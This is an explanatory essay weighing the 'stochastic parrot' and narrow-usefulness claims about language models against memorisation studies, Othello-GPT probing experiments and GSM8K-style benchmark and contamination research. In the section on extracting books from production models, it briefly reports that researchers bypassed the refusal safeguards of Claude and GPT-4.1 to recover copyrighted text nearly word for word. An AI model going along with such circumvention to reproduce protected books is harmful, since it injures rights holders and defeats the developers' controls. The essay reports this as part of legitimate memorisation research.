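# Judging what language models can do: benchmarks and practical experience

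## The two claims and the evidence used to test them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time, at each step computing how likely every possible next piece is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and so do tools that write software or search the web with little supervision. People disagree about whether the models only reproduce their training text, perhaps in shuffled form, and about whether they help with more than a few kinds of task. These questions are independent, though people tend to argue them together, as if answering the first settled the second. Even a model that only recombined old text could help draft routine letters, and wholly original text is not necessarily useful.

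### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Developers first pre-train the model. They give it the start of a passage, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the actual next token would have received a slightly higher probability. After weeks or months of this, over billions or trillions of examples, the developers have a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

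Post-training supplies that tendency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the main methods. Developers train the model further on chosen examples or reward the outputs that human raters prefer. For mathematics and programming, they can also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks each answer and the training reinforces whatever produced the correct ones. According to the same review, earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more data, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. So "it only predicts the next word" is a fair description of only the first stage of training.

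An agent is a language model that uses tools in steps, for example to run code or browse the web, until it signals that the task is finished. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is called its harness. If someone asks an agent to fix a bug, the model outputs a command, the harness runs it and passes back the result, and the cycle repeats. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and harness together, and the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another.

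### The parrot paper and its authors' later views

The best-known wording of the copying claim comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Most of the paper is about energy use, bias, and training data too large for anyone to document, but it also describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how they combine and "without any reference to meaning". The paper calls such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means that chance plays a part.

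The argument behind the phrase comes from an earlier paper, Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. Understanding e means recovering i. Because training text contains only the expressions, they conclude that no amount of it can teach a system the relation. They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, then cuts the line and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply followed similar messages before. But when the islander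 is fleeing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer, since it never learned what sticks or bears are.

Bender and Koller cite evidence for their side too. Niven and Kao experimented on BERT, a Google language model that had scored surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Once they added altered examples, so that telltale words no longer gave the answers away, BERT did no better than guessing.

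Bender has not retracted the description. In *Stochastic Parrots* (2026), a blog post subtitled "Frequently Unasked Questions", she explains that the phrase was an attempt to make vivid what language models do when people use them to generate text. She now also calls them synthetic text extruding machines. She denies ever having said that "AI" is a stochastic parrot, because she rejects "AI" as a name for any technology. She also objects when people report her as calling a model "just" a parrot, because the word places models on a scale she did not choose. She went further in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, where, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when the output is correct, "that is just by chance". Taken literally, this claim is easy to test, since chance accuracy on four-option questions is 25%. The charitable reading is that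 nothing in the process is directed at truth, so correct answers are a by-product.

In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Margaret Mitchell (2026), another author of the 2021 paper, instead describes "stochastic parrot" as a name for an error in logic, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that fluent models are intelligent. On that reading, the phrase is a warning about readers. It doesn't predict any particular failure, so no test score could refute it.

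### Four versions of the copying claim

Critics can share the "stochastic parrot" slogan but mean different things by it. In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Manheim (2026) distinguishes seven readings and assesses how well each holds up. Manheim considers two no longer tenable, that models merely tabulate which tokens follow which and that they cannot revise what they hold in response to new evidence. Manheim considers three others weakened but not defeated. These are that models' competence is brittle, that they have the wrong kind of internal process for reasoning, and that they have no goals. Experiments cannot test the last two, that nobody can hold a model accountable for what it says and that models lack some non-computational ingredient such as a soul. Manheim objects that a critic who loses on one reading can switch to another without admitting it.

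Manheim's taxonomy is useful but a little unfair to the 2021 paper on the first reading, because Bender and colleagues explicitly contrast older models that counted short word sequences with newer ones that can keep a text on topic for paragraphs. The taxonomy also lacks a separate item for plain copying, which is a gap for testing purposes. Four versions are enough to organise the evidence.

The *verbatim version* is the claim that the outputs are copied text. It depends on memorisation, the storing of training text so that the model can reproduce it. Anyone with access to the training data can test the claim by searching the data for the model's output. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro compares a model with 70 billion weights, which fills about 140 gigabytes, with a training text of 4 to 15 terabytes. The text is some 30 to 100 times bigger, so the strongest form of the claim, that the model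 is a complete lookup table, can't be true. The model can still store a good many passages, and finding out how much models store requires measurement. Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that people could extract personal details from large models by prompting them.

The *fade-out version* accepts that outputs are new but holds that models succeed less as tasks move further from their training examples. It denies generalisation, which here means success on tasks that differ from those in the training data. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) distinguishes several uses of the word: good performance on data that developers held back, an algorithm that works on many types of data, and a machine that learns as flexibly as a person, a use she considers harmful to the science. The fade-out version concerns the first use, for which it matters how far a task is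 from the training data. That distance ranges from small, for a familiar sum with new numbers, to large, for an unsolved research problem. A test of generalisation fails if the model's training data contains the test questions or close variants of them, a problem called contamination, because the test then measures memory instead.

The *no-model version* holds that a language model has no internal representation of its subject. For example, it might output legal chess moves while nothing inside it corresponds to the board. The 2021 paper makes a similar claim when it denies that generated text rests on "any model of the world". Researchers can test this by training a second, simpler program to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, then altering that activity and checking whether the next move changes to match. Both steps are necessary because information can be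 present in a network without affecting what the network does.

The *no-meaning version* holds that the model's words have no meaning for it. Part of this claim is empirical. Bender and Koller use the bear episode to predict that a system trained only on text will fail at tasks that require connecting words to the world, and successes on such tasks count against that prediction. But they also say that such a system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", so a defender can dismiss any success by saying the test was not sensitive enough. The rest of the claim is philosophical. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, a model that answers every question correctly may still mean nothing by its answers. Someone who thinks understanding a word is just using it correctly will disagree, and no further experiment will settle the disagreement.

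The premise about training is also out of date. Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained *only* to predict strings. In their version for the programming language Java, a program's meaning is the function from its inputs to its outputs, and the imagined training data contain code but no examples of what the code does. Developers supply that missing information when they reward a model for writing programs that pass tests. The argument as stated therefore no longer covers the systems people use, although this doesn't show that the model understands English.

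### The mimicry trap

Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London who studies insects, thinks that much scepticism about language models falls into the mimicry trap, in which an observer has decided in advance that some entity cannot have an ability. When the entity does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the observer reclassifies it as imitation or surface pattern and keeps the original view. Gilestro finds the same error in the study of animals. When New Caledonian crows made hooked tools, sceptics attributed this to instinct, then to conditioning, then to a specialised adaptation, and raised the standard of evidence with each new result.

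His remedy is to ask the sceptic what would change their mind. The answer must be a test that someone could run, it must count equally for a human or an animal that passed it, and the sceptic must name it before the results come in.

Formally, let E be the "real understanding" that a model supposedly lacks, and let D be everything observable about the model, both its behaviour and its internal workings. If a model with E and a model without it would look exactly alike, then P(D | E) = P(D | not E), and Bayes' rule gives P(E | D) = P(E), so the observer's belief about E stays the same whatever they see. This is correct, but if E leaves no trace, nobody can gather evidence that a model has it either. Gilestro chooses between the two possibilities, that the model has E or lacks it, with Ockham's razor, the principle of not assuming more things than the explanation needs, but a convinced sceptic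 can decline to use the razor there.

The verbatim, fade-out and no-model versions of the parrot claim all meet Gilestro's three demands, since a specific observation would refute each one. The no-meaning version is harder to judge. Bender and Koller stated their condition in advance and would presumably apply it to an octopus as readily as to a computer, which satisfies two of the demands, but the third, a test that can be run, is a problem. Someone who would hold a view whatever the evidence is using a flawed method, but the view may still be true.

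Gilestro concedes that doubts about grounding, the connection between words and things, raise an open empirical question, and that routine checks for contamination are necessary. He objects to critics who blame contamination for every result without checking. He makes his strongest claims about agents and finished products, and very few about base models. The 2021 paper was about base models, and he calls its description reasonable for the systems of that time. A fair amount of the disagreement is between people describing different systems. One writer who had sympathised with the parrot label says in *on flocks* that he is stepping back from it for agent systems.

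### Three versions of the narrow-use claim

The dispute over usefulness has received less philosophical attention, and its claims are vaguer. Bender's (2023) lecture slides, *ChatGP-why*, ask when, if ever, synthetic text is safe, appropriate and desirable. In another lecture, Bender applied the question to medicine, giving criteria for an appropriate use and sample uses to judge against them. Whether a use is desirable is partly an ethical question, which measuring performance cannot settle. The part that evidence can test has three versions.

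The *few-tasks version* of the claim is that models help with only a few kinds of task, perhaps drafting text and writing code. Testers can refute it by showing that models help with tasks from many occupations, provided that the tasks are chosen by people who don't already favor the model.

The *checkable-only version* is the claim that models do well only where answers are easy to check. One reason to expect this is that developers can train hardest on tasks with verifiable rewards, which exist only where software can mark the answer. Good performance on work such as reports or designs, where an expert has to judge quality, would count against the claim.

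The *no-net-gain version* is that models produce decent work, but the time people spend checking it cancels the benefit. Suppose a task takes h minutes by hand, instructing the model and checking its work takes c minutes, and the model succeeds with probability p. If the person does the whole task by hand whenever the model fails, the expected time with the model is c + (1 − p)h, so the model saves time only when c < ph. For a one-hour task and a model that succeeds 80% of the time, instructing and checking must take less than 48 minutes. Even an unreliable model can save time on a task that is easy to check, but no model saves time on a task that takes as long to check as to do. This calculation assumes that the person catches every error. Missed errors cause further problems, sometimes serious ones.

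### Benchmarks, trials, surveys and experience

A controlled evaluation is any test in which the tester sets the tasks, conditions and scoring. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which can be used to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. When a task has no single correct answer, graders may use a rubric, which is a list of requirements for the work they are marking.

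The weak link is between the task and the phenomenon. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A school arithmetic test written in long, difficult sentences has poor construct validity, because a child who calculates well but reads badly will fail it. Bean and colleagues point out that an exam that forbids calculators contains numbers chosen to make the sums easy, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles awkward numbers. They reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity, and that 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Bender goes further in her encyclopedia article, where she considers a claim about "reasoning" unsupported without a theory of how the system gets its answers, because the claim extrapolates from a finite list of questions.

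External validity is how well a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. A car's fuel consumption measured on a flat test track can be accurate and still mislead a driver who commutes over hills in winter. Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release scores often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

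If programmers who choose to use AI finish sooner than those who don't, the tool may have helped, or faster programmers may have been more likely to choose it. A randomised trial helps separate these explanations by assigning AI assistance to people or tasks by chance, so that other differences tend to even out if the trial is large enough. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the models tested may be out of date by the time the results appear. Surveys are much cheaper and can reach thousands of people, but a survey about time saved records only what respondents believe they saved.

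Direct experience is what people learn by using a model on their own tasks, without a fixed protocol. Its advantage is that the tasks are real and include the half-explained requirements and old files that benchmark designers leave out. Private work is also unlikely to have appeared in the training data. The main problem is the selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks observed differ systematically from those left out. Enthusiasts keep using the tools and write about them, while people whose first attempts went badly often stop. People also share spectacular results and ridiculous failures more widely than dull failures. One well-documented success is enough to refute a claim that models *cannot* do something, but estimating how often they succeed requires counting the failures as well.

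## How much text models copy, and what Othello-GPT learned

The verbatim version of the copying claim is the easiest to test. A researcher gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with the real ending. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain a k-token string p immediately followed by s, and the model outputs exactly s when given p. The software picks the most likely token at every step, so the output is not random.

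They applied the definition to GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters (weights), trained on a public 825-gigabyte collection called The Pile. A passage counted as memorised if the model got the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly right. Each tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of memorised passages. The models reproduced passages that occurred often in The Pile far more readily than those that occurred only a few times. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. These percentages are high because the researchers deliberately over-represented repeated text in the sample. From a random sample, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1% of The Pile was extractable from the largest model.

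A good predictor can guess some endings without having seen them, such as the next numbers in a consecutive list. GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on different data, served as a baseline. It completed about 6% of the same passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the GPT-Neo completions came from memory.

The paper warned that memorisation would probably get worse as models grew. But in its own tests, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family memorised a smaller fraction of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. Two possible reasons are that Meta had removed duplicates from OPT's training data and that this data differed somewhat from The Pile, but the experiment could not separate the two.

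### Memorised books

Average rates hide large differences between texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They moved a 100-token window along each book and calculated the probability that the model, given the first half of the window, would produce the second half exactly. This is the product of 50 token probabilities, so it is tiny unless each one is close to 100%. Even at 90% per token, it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%.

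Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it regenerated almost the entire book. It had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel from the same collection. Pythia 12B, a smaller model also trained on Books3, had memorised hardly any of either book. Models clearly don't memorise every book they are trained on. They are more likely to memorise popular books because other websites quote them, and several companies' models had memorised the same famous passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*.

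Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on books published after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In one of these books, the most likely passage had a probability of about 1 in 10 quadrillion.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing books, but these do not remove the text from the weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from August and September 2025 that recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. The researchers recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1, but it refused to continue after the first chapter, so that figure is weak evidence of how much the model had stored. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced text only after the researchers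 bypassed their safeguards. Across the eleven copyrighted books they tried, most experiments recovered 10% or less.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared training text with similar text the model cannot have seen to determine how unlikely a completion must be to count as evidence of memory. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that predated the end of its training and 5,000 from later entries. When the model had to produce 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the older passages. The test's false-positive rate, which they set from the newer passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent copying was just predictable text. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Short matches, such as a familiar phrase in a chatbot's answer, are therefore poor evidence of copying.

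The same method separates what a model has stored from what users are likely to see. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The weakest memorised passages had a probability of around 10^-21. At a thousand attempts per second, producing one of them would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. But tests for exact matches miss some copying. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a model can sometimes produce a near-verbatim copy of a work that nobody can extract verbatim.

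### How much a model can store

Gilestro's comparison of file sizes rules out a complete copy of the training data, but it doesn't show how much text the weights hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this using random strings of 64 tokens, with each token chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Each token takes log₂ 2048 = 11 bits to specify, so each string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. After training a model on the strings, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the strings using the model's predictions. The reduction from the original number of bits is the amount the model has stored. General skill can't account for this reduction, because random strings contain no patterns that help predict the next token.

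As Morris and colleagues added random strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off. The ceiling was about 25 million bits for a model with 6.9 million parameters, and roughly 3.6 bits per parameter across models. Other experiments give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on artificial facts for *Physics of Language Models* (2024) and got about 2 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines their estimate with Morris's into a range of 2 to 4. A random-data experiment modelled on Morris's, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave only about 0.8. The number evidently depends on the set-up. Applying the 3.6 figure to any model in ordinary use is also an extrapolation, because Morris's random-string experiments stopped at 20 million parameters.

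That hardly matters for a rough calculation. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put its 15 trillion tokens of training text at about 7 terabytes. That is less than 4 bits per token, while a plain text file uses 8 bits for a single letter, so the figure only makes sense for heavily compressed text. Even compared with this compressed size, 3.6 gigabytes is only about 0.05% of the total. The share would still be small if the 3.6-bit estimate were far too low. The model's entire file is about 32 gigabytes, so even if it stored nothing but compressed text, it would hold less than 0.5% of the training data.

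But a model that used 3.6 gigabytes only to store books could hold about 13,000 the length of *The Great Gatsby*, which has about 270,000 characters, without compression. Which passages a model stores depends largely on how often they are repeated. If a passage occurs a thousand times in training, the weights are adjusted in its favour a thousand times, but the model needs to store it only once. This is why a model with room for a tiny fraction of its training text can still recite a famous novel or a common software licence.

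Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text and found that the models began to predict unseen text better once the training data exceeded their capacity. One explanation is that a model without room to store individual passages has to rely on patterns that many passages share. With large training sets, the models completed passages from training about as often as passages they had never seen, and the researchers attributed all the successful extractions there to generalisation. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues disputed the broader suggestion that extraction is unreliable evidence of memory, partly because the supposedly unseen text may have had near-duplicates in the training data. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from their data, and models most often copy passages verbatim when those passages are repeated many times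 in training.

A striking example of copying is weak evidence about what else a model can do, because memorising more doesn't necessarily mean generalising less. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) trained sets of models that differed only in how strongly the training rewarded confident predictions. They put 50 questions from each of five benchmarks into the training data and held back the others. As they strengthened the reward, the models got better at the questions they had seen, while accuracy on the unseen ones stayed about the same.

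The extraction studies all prompt models with text from the training data or ask for a particular book, so they are a poor guide to how much of an ordinary answer is copied. Carlini and colleagues mention a report that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, rarely output memorised code unless the prompt contained a long excerpt very similar to its training data. A cleaner test of whether a model can do more than copy is to give it sequences that cannot have occurred in training.

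### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player has to know the discs' current colours to work out which moves are legal, but a list of past moves doesn't give these directly.

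In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four occupied at the start. The researchers did not give it the rules or any information about which squares are adjacent. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

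To check whether the model had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues removed a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of all possible games. Black has four possible opening moves, and they excluded every game that began with one of them, C5. A model trained on 20 million of the remaining games had an error rate of only 0.02%, although it had never seen the test sequences. Some of the same board positions may have come up in training through a different order of moves, but the model received only moves, not positions. The four openings are also mirror images or rotations of each other, so the excluded games were not very different from the rest. However, the model was not told about this symmetry, and it could not have copied the games.

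The legal moves could still have come from a long list of statistical rules of thumb, so Li and colleagues examined the network's internal calculations. To make its prediction, the network calculates 512 numbers, called activations, for every move in the sequence at each layer. They trained a small separate program, called a probe, to work out from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The comparison matters because a powerful enough probe might reconstruct the board by itself from traces of the moves.

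Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. Partway through a game, they altered the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, for example one with a white disc changed to black, and let the network finish its calculation. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both wrong moves and missing ones. The model averaged 2.68 errors per case without the intervention and 0.12 with it.

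They repeated this with boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contains such a board, so memorised continuations can hardly explain the result.

One weakness was that the probe had to be a small neural network. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Li and colleagues had used the wrong labels. Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate, and the researchers could change who owned a disc in the model's representation by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations. This makes it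 much less likely that the probes were working out the board themselves. The researchers also found that late in the game the model often computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it probably uses shortcuts as well.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. It matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples.

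These experiments refute the no-model version as a general claim about systems that learn by predicting the next token, but they don't show that a chatbot has an accurate model of everything it discusses. Othello has exact rules and a known correct board for every sequence of moves, while the sticks and bears in Bender and Koller's thought experiment don't come with known correct answers.

### Accurate predictions from incoherent maps

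Legal moves are weaker evidence of an internal model than they seem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of anything, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

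They propose comparing longer continuations instead. If two sequences lead to the same situation, a model with an accurate picture should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, the model should allow at least one continuation after one sequence that it doesn't allow after the other. A model can fail either check even when nearly all its individual predictions are valid.

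Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The models did very well by the usual standards. Nearly 100% of their turns were valid, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations even seemed to encode the taxi's current location. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' predictions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route-finding also broke down when the researchers introduced detours. So a successful probe doesn't guarantee that the whole representation is coherent.

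The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passes these checks, while the version Li and colleagues trained on championship games fails. Random play leads to many strange positions that experts would avoid, which may force a model to learn the rules more completely. But the championship dataset was also much smaller, with about 140,000 games compared to 20 million, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

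Vafa and other colleagues later reported a similar problem in physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on the orbits of planets, and it learned to predict them accurately. They then used what they call an inductive bias probe to test how the model extrapolated from a small amount of new information. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate in line with Newton's law of gravity, but the forces this model predicted followed a nonsensical law.

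*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that a network's inductive biases, the preferences for some patterns over others that come from its design and training, guide which kind of world model it learns. Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Newton explained them by a force. Either approach can predict where a planet will be next, so a model can predict accurately without learning about forces. If the paper is right, the missing force law reflects how researchers built and trained that particular network, rather than an inherent limit of prediction. A network that had learned only Kepler's ellipses would still have a model of the solar system, though a shallower one than Newton's.

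In the 2025 experiments, models that did better on the inductive bias probe also did better after further training on new tasks that depended on the same underlying rules. Like Othello-GPT, the taxi and planet models were each built for a single narrow subject, so neither its success nor their failures necessarily carry over to general chatbots. But the failures show that a model can score well on familiar problems without learning the rules behind them well, and that small changes to the problems can reveal this.

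## Maths questions rewritten, and test questions leaked into training

If the fade-out version of the copying claim is right, models will do worse on questions that differ from their training examples. School maths is convenient for testing this because new questions of a familiar kind are easy to write and each has one right answer. Researchers have tested it either by changing the questions they give to the same model or by changing the training data and asking the same questions.

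Most of this work starts from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. One of them asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. OpenAI set aside 1,319 of them as a test, but those are public too, so later models may have been trained on them. By June 2024, developers were reporting scores above 95% for their best models.

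### A new test made to match the old one

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new questions. The researchers' employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check the questions without help from language models. It was hard to make the new test as difficult as GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the questions without seeing the answers, and the team threw out every question where the solver's answer differed from the original, about a third of the total. The team also dropped questions until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

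Several checks suggest that this worked. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new question in a group of five, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old questions and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new test may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K scored about the same on both tests, but one, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the questions in either, which makes it a poor measure of difficulty.

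Some models did clearly worse on the new questions. Yi-6B-Chat fell from 43.7% to 35.7%, the largest drop, and Microsoft's Phi-2 fell from 56.6% to 50.4%. The strongest models' scores barely changed. GPT-4o went from 93.1% to 92.9%, and Claude 3 Opus scored 2 points higher on the new test. Nearly all the models from the French company Mistral did worse on GSM1k, but the largest, Mistral Large, did not. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has also seen the test.

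The weaker models had learned something general too. Phi-2 solved half of a set of questions that cannot have been in its training data, and a model that had only memorised answers would have solved none.

Leaked questions seem to explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they might have been trained on it, tended to have bigger gaps between the two scores, but the correlation was modest (0.36). The Llemma models had hardly any gap, even though their training data included a few GSM8K questions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but did not assign the test an unusually high probability. Developers can fit a model too closely to a test without training on it, for example by collecting similar questions to train on or by releasing whichever version scores best.

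### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose a model gets 90% on the 1,319 old questions and 85% on the 1,205 new ones. Even if both tests were equally hard for it, the scores would differ a little, because each test is only a sample of the questions that someone could have written. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. For two separate sets of questions it is

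SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. Here this gives √(0.90 × 0.10/1,319 + 0.85 × 0.15/1,205) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. The gap of 5 points is almost four times as large. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 7.6 points, and chance alone would produce a gap this big less than once in 5,000 tries.

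With only 100 questions in each test, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and the same gap would mean very little.

The formula accounts only for chance variation from sampling. The new questions could be harder, with longer sentences or larger numbers, or the new answer key could contain more mistakes. The marking software could also be at fault. Zhang and colleagues' software takes the last number in the response as the answer, so it marks a correct answer wrong if another number follows it. The standard error would reflect none of these problems, so the checks with human solvers matter as much as the statistics.

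Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 3.8 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8k, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. Leaked GSM8k questions could not explain this, but with more than 60 models in the study, a few gaps of that size will turn up by chance. The paper calls its significance test two-tailed, meaning that it counts gaps in either direction, but the p-values are those of a one-tailed test. For example, Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct's drop of 2.6 points has a listed p-value of 0.028, which should be about 0.056. The largest drops remain clearly significant after this correction.

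### New names, new numbers and extra clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) generated questions from templates, which is faster than writing them by hand. They replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K questions with blanks, then filled in each question's blanks 50 different ways to make 5,000 questions. Every version of a question needs the same steps, so a model that has learned the method should do about equally well on all of them.

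They also made longer versions of the questions. One question gives the price of a phone call as $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes. One added clause lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and a second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10. A last set of questions adds a clause that should not change the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Oliver has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

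These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the 25 models:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
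| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered scores by far the most, and it generally didn't help to show a model eight solved versions of the same question that left out the clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

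The results with extra clauses are the least informative of these, because any solver who sometimes slips will do worse on longer problems. A solver who gets each step right 97% of the time will finish four steps correctly 89% of the time and eight steps only 78% of the time, even without relying on memory. A constant slip rate doesn't quite fit the table, though. Gemma 2 lost 14% of its correct answers with the first clause and 39% of the remainder with the second. That might be a sign of fragile reasoning, or the second clause, a conditional discount, might just be a harder step than the first, which adds another price band.

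Some of the published scores also look like copying errors. Llama 3 8B and its chat version have identical scores and error margins on four of the five kinds of new question, although their scores on the original questions differed by 13 points.

### Doubts about the drops

The small drops in score from changing names and numbers may be due to chance, because the samples are small. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) point out that each original score comes from only 100 questions, so a score of 88% could easily have been 82% or 93% with another sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact. In a later version of their paper, they accept that the drops are not statistically significant on their critics' assumptions.

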